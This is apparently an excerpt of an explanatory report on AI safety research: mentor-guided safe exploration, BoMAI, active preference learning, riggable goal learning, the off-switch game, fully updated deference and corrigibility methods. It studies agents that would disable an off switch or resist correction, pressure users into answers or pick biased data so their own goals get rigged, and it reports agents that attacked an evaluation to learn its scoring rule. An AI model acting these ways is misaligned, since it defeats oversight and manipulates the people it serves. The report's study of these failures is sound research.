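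V(m, k) is the information that Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps under the mentor. The sum runs over every length m and over k from 0 to m − 1. The constant η sets how readily Mentee asks for help. For example, if η is 0.1 and Mentee expects 4 bits from a single step with the mentor, the m = 1 term adds ½ × 0.4 = 0.2 to the probability. Counting recent values of V as well as the current one makes the mentor more likely to keep control for all m steps, which matters when Mentee can observe something only after a long sequence of actions.

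Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of Mentee deferring to the mentor goes to zero, and that Mentee's expected reward eventually at least matches what the mentor would get. The first result holds because Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it can't gain infinite information, as it would if it kept a substantial chance of deferring forever. The second holds because, once Mentee has nothing more to learn from the mentor, it can predict how much reward the mentor's policy would get and chooses a policy it expects to do at least as well.

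Both proofs assume that the true world and the mentor's true policy are among Mentee's hypotheses. They also require an agent whose planning horizon doesn't keep growing as it ages.

The guarantee about reward is weaker than it sounds, because it compares Mentee with a mentor who takes over from Mentee's current position. If Mentee is already in a trap, the guarantee still holds because the mentor could do no better there. Cohen and colleagues say that only the exploration is safe. Mentee can still destroy itself while pursuing reward if it generalizes badly to something it hasn't seen.

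They tested an approximate version on a 10 × 10 grid. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 at every step forever. Reward dispensers were at least five moves from the start and gave 1 point 75% of the time. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random.

Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than its mentor. It also earned more than the Thompson sampling agent, BayesExp and Inq, all of which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to its mentor on about 6.7% of its steps.

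The agents' initial beliefs help to explain the result. Each agent began by giving every cell a 25% chance of being a trap. One step in a trap cancels the average reward from 40 steps at a dispenser, so an unknown cell is very risky to enter. Thompson sampling doesn't account for this risk, because it draws one possible map and acts as if that map were correct. Any given unknown cell is safe on three out of four such maps. Mentee can learn which cells are safe by watching the mentor cross them.

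The test therefore shows that a mentor who knows every trap can keep an explorer out of them. This mentor never made a mistake, so the test is weak evidence about mentors who do.

### What the mentor has to know

Mentee's mentor doesn't need to be good at the task, but people must be able to trust the mentor not to cause the harm they fear. The mentor's care for others also protects bystanders during exploration. A mentor who reads private email would pass that practice on to Mentee as useful data.

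Some earlier methods instead let the person block dangerous actions as they arise. Cohen and colleagues think this is better than Mentee if the person can recognize every dangerous action, but they doubt that anyone can in a complex world. A pilot, for example, might never fly a dangerous sequence of maneuvers simply because it is unfamiliar, yet fail to see the danger when an autopilot proposes it.

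A stricter approach, credited to Kosoy, allows an action in a given state only if the agent has seen the mentor take it there. This works when the world has a limited number of states that the agent can fully observe. In a world where no situation ever repeats exactly, the agent would never be allowed to act.

Developers might want to replace the mentor with a model trained to predict the mentor's actions. They could then penalize the agent for its KL divergence from the model's predictions. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) argues that this doesn't reliably constrain an advanced agent when the model is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted policy, such as the mentor's.

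Suppose the mentor would never take some harmful action. Its true probability is then zero, so an agent that takes it has an infinite divergence from the mentor. A predictor that has watched the mentor decline the action 1,000 times might still give it a probability of about 1 in 1,000. Measured against that predictor, an agent that takes the action for certain incurs a penalty of only about 10 bits, which a large enough reward can outweigh. The paper proposes a different principle, "Don't do anything I mightn't do". It also reports some evidence for the problem from a fine-tuned language model, though it describes current systems as too weak to show the predicted failure precisely.

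### BoMAI

An agent with a careful mentor can still seek power once it acts for itself. A reward-maximizing agent might take control of the process that gives it rewards and stop people from interfering. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an earlier agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), designed to remove that incentive.

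BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages, replies and gives it rewards. The episode ends when the operator opens the door to leave. BoMAI maximizes only the reward for the current episode, and it can't affect the outside world until that reward is final, so gaining power outside the room would not increase that reward.

| | Mentee | BoMAI |
|---|---|---|
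| When the mentor takes over | For single steps, often several in a row | For whole episodes |
| What the agent maximizes on its own | Discounted future reward | Reward in the current episode |
| Which beliefs it plans with | The average of all its hypotheses | Its single most probable hypothesis |
| What separates it from the world | Nothing | A sealed room |

BoMAI also sets its exploration probability by expected information gain, but the rule is simpler:

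exploration probability = min{ 1, η × expected information gain }

The finite supply of information limits how much BoMAI explores. Suppose η is 0.1 and BoMAI expects to gain 1 bit from an episode with the mentor. It explores with probability 10%, so it expects to gain at least 0.1 bits from the episode. If it starts with 20 bits of uncertainty, it can expect at most 200 such episodes, and the mentor would take over in about 20 of them.

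By the theorem, the squares of the exploration probabilities have a finite sum, but the agent may still need the mentor indefinitely. For example, a probability of 1/i in episode i would satisfy the theorem, and the mentor would take over about 7 times in the first 1,000 episodes, about 14 times in the first million, and infinitely many times overall.

The sealed room protects people from deliberate interference only after BoMAI has learned how its setup works. Once the operator leaves with BoMAI's advice, any harm from that advice has no effect on BoMAI's reward. BoMAI is also impossible to build as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world under a vast number of hypotheses, so it is best read as a proof that the incentive to interfere can be absent in principle.

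### How often the agent has to ask

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) puts the chance of catastrophe directly into the objective. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent maximizes the product of the payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The agent can ask a mentor what to do a limited number of times.

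The chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of the chances of avoiding it in each round, so it shrinks as the agent gathers more data. A risk of 0.1% per round gives a 63% chance of catastrophe over 1,000 rounds. Reducing the risk to 0.001% per round lowers this to 1%, but over a million rounds catastrophe is again almost certain.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) explains that irreversible mistakes require a stricter standard of success. An ordinary learner can succeed while its total number of mistakes keeps growing, as long as the rate falls. It might make 32 mistakes in 1,000 rounds and 1,000 in a million. When mistakes are irreversible, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor's must approach zero as the planned number of rounds grows, for example from 3% over 1,000 rounds to 0.1% over a million.

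Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, any algorithm either asks the mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an algorithm could learn in an ordinary setting, where no mistake is catastrophic, their algorithm comes arbitrarily close to the mentor's level of safety, and the share of rounds in which it asks for help goes to zero.

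This safety guarantee is stronger than Mentee's because it covers everything the agent does, including the rounds in which it acts alone. But it applies to fewer problems, since Mentee's results hold in every computable world. Under either guarantee, the agent is at best about as safe as its mentor, so neither offers much protection if the mentor causes a catastrophe once a year.

### Information as a means

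An agent may seek information even when it isn't rewarded for doing so. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that, with some idealization, gaining information can only expand an agent's options. Suppose an agent can choose among three actions. If it first runs a test with two possible results, it can choose an action for each result, which gives it nine plans. Three of these plans choose the same action whatever the result, so the agent keeps its original options, and the test can't leave it worse off by its own standards unless running the test has a downside for the agent. A test that harms only other people has no such downside.

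In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published by METR in August, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their evaluation calculated scores. The agents sought this information to get a passing score, so the incident is not evidence of how an information-gain objective affects an agent.

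## Learning goals from self-chosen evidence

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to find out their evaluation's scoring rule. Developers can also build an agent that doesn't know what people want and has to learn it by asking questions or watching what people do. Such an agent chooses much of the evidence that will determine its goal.

### Questions that separate candidate goals

Suppose a travel assistant doesn't know whether its user wants to save time or money, and gives each goal a probability of one half. It can show the user two trips and ask which is better. In *active preference learning*, an agent chooses such questions by how much it expects to learn about the goal from the answers.

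The assistant needs a model of how a goal leads to an answer. A common choice is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that the user picks trip A over trip B is

P(A) = exp(r(A)) / [ exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) ]

where r is the reward under the goal in question. Suppose each hour costs one unit of reward if the user cares about time, and each $100 costs one unit if the user cares about money.

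| Choice the assistant offers | Predictive entropy (bits) | Expected entropy given the goal (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two trips of the same length and price | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One trip that is 2 hours faster and also $200 cheaper | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |
| One trip 2 hours faster, the other $200 cheaper | 1 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| One trip 4 hours faster, the other $400 cheaper | 1 | 0.13 | 0.87 |

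This is BALD with goals as the hypotheses, and it favors the last question.

An answer is evidence only about what the user noticed. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) has people compare two movements of a robot. For each question, it adds a weight for each feature, where zero means the person ignored that feature. If the travel assistant's user never saw the prices, picking the faster trip doesn't show that the user would pay for speed.

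Watching a user may not reveal their goal, even when asking would. Suppose a tea drinker has to boil water, while a coffee drinker is equally likely to boil water or use an espresso machine. Seeing the user boil water raises the probability that they want tea only from 1/2 to 2/3, even if the user never makes mistakes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that there is an upper limit, short of certainty, on the confidence this kind of inference can give when the observed action is optimal under both goals.

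Language models can also pick questions this way. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, tested a method on the game 20 Questions that repeats four steps:

1. The model lists possible answers to the puzzle and discards those that contradict earlier replies.
2. It proposes several questions.
3. For each question, it estimates how someone would reply if each possible answer were the right one.
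4. It asks the question with the highest expected information gain.

In one example, the question "Is this person European?" has an information gain of 0.80 bits. Asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal has nearly the same predictive entropy but a gain of only 0.01 bits, because the reply would be uncertain even if the model knew who the person was. Choosing questions by information gain raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over prompting the model to ask questions, and it noticeably improved film recommendations. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026), a shopping assistant that chose its questions this way was more likely to find the customer's preferred product.

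The discarding step matters because language models don't reliably update on the replies they receive. Choudhury and colleagues found that even GPT-4o often listed answers that contradicted earlier replies and became confident too soon. An assistant with this fault could stop asking questions before identifying the user's goal.

The largest reported gain comes from *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In RLHF, people choose between pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a language model trains to earn high predicted rewards. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) adds an ensemble of output layers to the reward model to measure its uncertainty, and uses that uncertainty to select which responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model matched the results of standard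 training on 200,000.

Part of that gain came from updating both models continuously, which the standard method didn't do. The choices also came from a larger model trained on real human choices, rather than directly from people. Asghari and colleagues expect a thousandfold gain at a million comparisons, but they extrapolated this from much smaller runs.

### When a question is worth its cost

Information about a goal has no practical value if it wouldn't change what the agent does. If the fastest trip is also the cheapest, a travel assistant can book it without asking whether the user cares more about speed or price.

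*Active Reward Learning for Co-Robotic Vision Based Exploration in Bandwidth Limited Environments* (Jamieson, How and Girdhar, 2020) studies a robot that explores remote places, such as the deep sea. The robot can send only a few of its images to a scientist, who marks each as interesting or not. The paper compares choosing images by entropy, by information gain and by how much the label should improve the robot's route. In some simulated environments, the robot collected up to 17% more reward per mission with the third method than with the next-best one.

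*Information-directed sampling* weighs the cost of an action against what the agent learns from it. The agent sets the probabilities of its actions to minimize

information ratio = (expected loss)² / expected information gain

where the loss is the shortfall from the best possible action. Suppose an assistant serves its user one drink each morning and never finds out whether it was the right one. The right drink is worth 1 point and the wrong one 0. Asking a question takes up the morning's turn and costs 1 point, so its loss is 2. If serving the likelier drink has an expected loss of r, the ratio is smallest when the assistant asks with probability r / (2 − r).

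| Belief that the user wants tea | Expected loss from serving tea | Probability of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 33% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 5% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.5% |

The ratio depends only on the current step. At even odds, the assistant therefore asks just a third of the time, even if a thousand mornings remain and asking immediately would clearly be better.

*Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) applies the method to a toy alignment problem with a row of levers. Each lever gives outcome 1 with an unknown probability φ and outcome 0 otherwise. A person has an unknown preference θ between 0 and 1 for each lever, and the reward for a pull is θ if the outcome is 1 and 1 − θ if it is 0. The agent sees the outcomes but never the reward, so it has to learn about both the world and the person. At each step, it either pulls a lever or loses 1 point to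 ask the person a yes/no question about one lever.

Thompson sampling explored until it fell into traps in the tests with Mentee, but here it explores too little. It takes only actions that might be best, and asking a question is never best because it always loses a point. The agent therefore never asks and pulls levers at random forever.

Jeon and Van Roy also tested an agent that gathers information for a fixed time and then only acts on it, which they compare to the current practice of training a model on human feedback before deployment. With 16 levers, this agent failed to identify the best lever in a significant number of runs, even after trying each lever and each question 500 times, so its total loss kept growing in proportion to time. With information-directed sampling, total loss grew roughly with the square root of time, so four times as many steps only about doubled it.

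They also prove an upper bound on that loss after T steps with |A| possible actions:

total loss ≤ √(33 ln 4T) × |A|^(3/4) × T^(3/4)

For 16 levers and 16 questions, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss until T reaches about 1.1 billion. The simulation is therefore better evidence that the method is useful, although it covered only ten random versions of the problem.

### Asking and pressing

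The person in the lever problem has fixed preferences, and nothing the agent does can change their answers, but real users are easier to influence. Suppose an agent assigns equal probability to its user wanting tea and wanting coffee, and treats whatever the user says as final. It can ask a neutral question, or it can press the user until they say "tea".

| Action | Belief in tea afterward | Average belief in tea afterward | Entropy removed |
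|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 100% or 0%, equally often | 50% | 1 bit |
| Press | Always 100% | 100% | 1 bit |

Both actions remove all of the agent's uncertainty, but only asking is learning. The rule that can expose overconfidence in AutoDiscovery also separates asking from pressing. Expected future belief must equal present belief:

E[ p(θ | y) ] = p(θ)

If an agent is sure it will believe "tea" tomorrow, whatever the truth, it should either believe "tea" today or distrust the process that will convince it. More generally, its current belief should equal the average of the beliefs it expects to hold later. Asking the user satisfies this rule because the average belief stays at 50%, but pressing the user to say "tea" breaks it.

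The two formulas for expected information gain also give different values for pressing. The fall in entropy, H(θ) − E[H(θ | y)], is 1 bit, but the other form, H(y) − E[H(y | θ)], is zero because the agent can predict the reply with certainty. The formulas agree for a learner that updates by Bayes' rule, which this agent doesn't do because it ignores how it got the answer. Choudhury and colleagues point out that a language model's predictions about goals and about replies can also be inconsistent with each other. They calculate the score from the replies, so pressing would score zero if the model predicted its effect correctly.

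The agent has a reason to press if tea is easier to provide. Suppose it earns 10 points for serving tea to someone who wants tea, and 1 point for serving coffee to someone who wants coffee. Asking then earns 5.5 points on average, while pressing earns 10 by the agent's own count, even though half the users get the wrong drink. The agent is changing its own data, as the news site did by changing its audience, but the agent's data determine its goal.

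### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives exact definitions for agents that learn a goal while pursuing it. A learning process assigns each possible reward function R a probability P(R | h), where h is the complete history of the agent's actions and observations.

The process is *unriggable* if the expected reward function is the same whatever policy the agent follows:

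Σ over h and R of P(h | policy) P(R | h) R does not depend on the policy

Otherwise it is *riggable*. This is the rule about expected beliefs, applied to goals.

The process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the world μ determine the goal (or its probabilities) and the history only provides evidence about those facts:

P(R | h) = Σ over μ of P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be influenced. In the paper's main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the answer as final. The kind of process depends on what the child expects the parents to say:

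| What the child expects | Kind of process |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent answers independently, and either answer is equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |

If the parents' answers are independent, the child can't make either career more likely by choosing which one to ask. But if the parents disagree, the child's goal depends on that choice, so the facts alone don't determine the goal.

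A chess example shows why this can matter. A coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the flip, the agent can reverse the goal, so that it will want the other side to win. Either way, the goal is equally likely to be a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. The agent still reverses the goal, because losing deliberately is much easier than winning. The equivalent in the tea example would be recording the opposite of whatever the user says.

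Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has the same expected goals and the same best behavior as some uninfluenceable process over a larger set of worlds. The chess agent's behavior is therefore also optimal under some uninfluenceable process. An agent can't steer what it learns from an uninfluenceable process, but it may still learn the wrong goal.

A riggable learning process can lead an agent to accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose a child earns 10 points for being a banker and 1 for being a doctor, and asking the mother loses the child 1 point under either career. A child who already knows both answers still asks her, because being a banker after asking earns 10 − 1 = 9 points, which is more than the 1 point for being a doctor.

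Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a version of this problem in a grid of 12 squares, where each step lost the agent 0.1 points. The standard agent took its goal from the first parent it asked. If it asked nobody, it counted each career as half of its goal. They compared it with a counterfactual agent, whose goal was whatever the mother would say if the agent went straight to her. The true score in the table treats the mother's answer as correct.

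| Parents' answers | Standard agent's behavior | Its score by its own count | Its true score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Walks to the mother to hear an answer it could predict | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the banker's money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

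Designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by defining the goal as what a person would say if the agent followed a fixed policy. In the drinks example, the goal could be whatever the user would have said in reply to a neutral question. The agent would then learn nothing about its goal by pressing the user. But it has to predict an answer it may never hear, and someone has to define "neutral".

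Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while the agent runs is almost certainly riggable. Making the process uninfluenceable therefore requires people to settle a great deal in advance, but they usually want to be able to correct an agent later.

### The off-switch game

If an agent is uncertain about its goal, it may have a reason to let people correct it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot with a plan whose value to a person, U, it doesn't know. The robot can carry out the plan at once, propose it and let the person decide whether to switch the robot off, or switch itself off. Being off is worth 0. The robot's incentive to leave the decision to the person is

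incentive = E[ P(person allows the plan | U) × U ] − max{ E[U], 0 }

A perfectly rational person allows the plan only if U is positive. The robot's incentive to leave the switch working is then never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The person's decision gives the robot information about U, which the robot would lose by disabling the switch.

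Suppose the plan is worth 10 if it is good and −20 if it is harmful. The last column of the table gives the highest error rate at which the robot still defers, where an error means blocking a good plan or allowing a harmful one.

| Robot's probability that the plan is harmful | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Highest acceptable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
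| 2% | 9.4 | 9.8 | 4% |
| 0.2% | 9.94 | 9.98 | 0.4% |

The more confident the robot is, the fewer mistakes it tolerates from the person. This is sometimes right, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that if the person is not fully rational, a robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

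A developer could make the robot less certain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this strengthens the incentive to defer but makes the robot less useful, and that the loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from.

The result also depends on what the robot and the person each know. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that a robot with private information sometimes avoids shutdown in optimal play, even if the person is perfectly rational. Letting the two communicate a little can make the robot defer less.

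Carey (2017) shows in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that errors in the robot's model of possible goals can remove its incentive to wait for people. The off switch is supposed to protect people from robots with such errors, but in the table's example, a robot that wrongly gives harm a probability of zero has no reason to wait for anyone who might block a good plan.

### Fully updated deference

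A robot loses this reason to defer to people if it can learn what they want from another source. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that such a robot might disable its off switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 20% chance that its plan is harmful, and the person makes errors 10% of the time. Deferring is worth 6.8. If the person's old messages would show whether the plan is harmful, disabling the switch and reading them is worth 8.

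This objection is known as the problem of *fully updated deference*. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's response to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. It imagines an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color and is unsure only which color that is. Such an AI might listen to people about the color, but once it knows the answer, it has no reason to let them stop it. (Mentee defers less and less for a similar reason, as it runs out of things to learn from its mentor.)

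An agent that expects to work out its goal later has a reason to avoid shutdown even before it has learned anything, because shutdown would prevent it from acting on what it learns.

Defenders of goal uncertainty reply that the paperclip AI is dangerous because its hypotheses never included what people actually want, not because it fully updates. If they had, and if the AI had learned correctly, it would stop deferring only when it knew people's goals well enough to serve them better than by following their orders. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a related result by Milli and colleagues that an agent acting on inferred preferences can do better for imperfectly rational people than one that always obeys.

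This reply is right about the source of the error, but it doesn't protect people from it. They want an off switch partly because they may have given the agent the wrong hypotheses, and goal uncertainty doesn't help in that case.

If a developer made the agent believe that it could never resolve its uncertainty about a person's goals, the agent would learn nothing even when the person reached for the switch. If that action is informative about the person's goals, the person's other behavior probably is too.

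Another reply is that the agent may not fully update for a long time, and that people can keep improving its model of their preferences until then. This works only if they notice the model's errors before the agent becomes confident enough to resist correction.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) doesn't rely on uncertainty. The agent can take each action while accepting or rejecting updates to its goal, and its reward is

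reward = value of the action if the agent rejected updates + δ if it accepts them

where δ is a small bonus. If an action is worth 8 to an agent that rejects updates, taking the same action and accepting updates earns 8 + δ. The agent therefore accepts updates however much it has learned. It also gains nothing by steering what the updates contain, because its reward is calculated as if its goal would stay the same. The method requires a way for the agent to reject updates at no cost, and accurate estimates of what each action would then be worth.

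### Choosing data for the goals they produce

An agent can steer its goal by choosing what to read, without pressuring anyone. Armstrong (2015) observes in *Motivated Value Selection* that an agent that updates its values also selects the values it will have.

Suppose an agent can learn from an honest survey of its user, from a forum where every post recommends tea, or from no new data. Training on either source will settle its goal. As before, the right tea is worth 10 points, the right coffee 1 and the wrong drink 0, and the user is equally likely to want either. The agent's choice depends on how it values the future:

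| The agent judges the outcome by | Survey | Tea forum | No new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whichever goal it ends up with | 5.5 | 10 | 5 |
| Its present goal, which is to serve tea | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| The user's real goal, knowing that the forum is no evidence of it | 5.5 | 5 | 5 |

An agent that counts points under its future goal chooses the forum. An agent committed to tea avoids the survey, because the survey might change its goal to serving coffee. Only the agent that cares about the user's real goal chooses the survey. For a learner that starts at even odds and takes its data at face value, the survey and the forum each reduce entropy by 1 bit, so entropy reduction doesn't distinguish them.

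Armstrong and colleagues' grid experiment provides some evidence for the first kind of behavior. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent avoided asking and took the banker's money. But the researchers gave it an objective that rewards this choice, so the experiment doesn't show whether ordinary training would produce such an agent.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) supports the more hopeful case by proving that, under broad conditions, an agent uncertain about its own values gains expected utility by pausing to refine them. This gives an ideal agent a reason to seek evidence about its values, but it doesn't show whether a trained language model would behave like an ideal agent.

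*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) also raises the possibility that an agent that modifies itself might discard a concept such as consent because it doesn't need it to score well. People's corrections about consent would then look like noise to the agent. The paper doesn't claim to have validated this in deployed systems.

None of these results shows a language model choosing training data to steer its own goals, so that remains a conjecture. There is better evidence that an agent's behavior can drift without such a plan. The customer-service agent learned to grant bad refunds because of records it had collected, and nothing in that test suggests that it foresaw or sought the change.

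A developer can use the rule about expected beliefs to test for steering. Suppose 100 randomly chosen users get a fixed, neutral question, and another 100 get whatever question the agent chooses. If 50 users in the first group say "tea" and 80 in the second do, the agent's questions are almost certainly influencing the answers, since chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 7. The test would miss an agent that recorded the opposite of every answer, because an even split stays even when reversed. The developer has to compare the agent's records with what the users said to find that fault.
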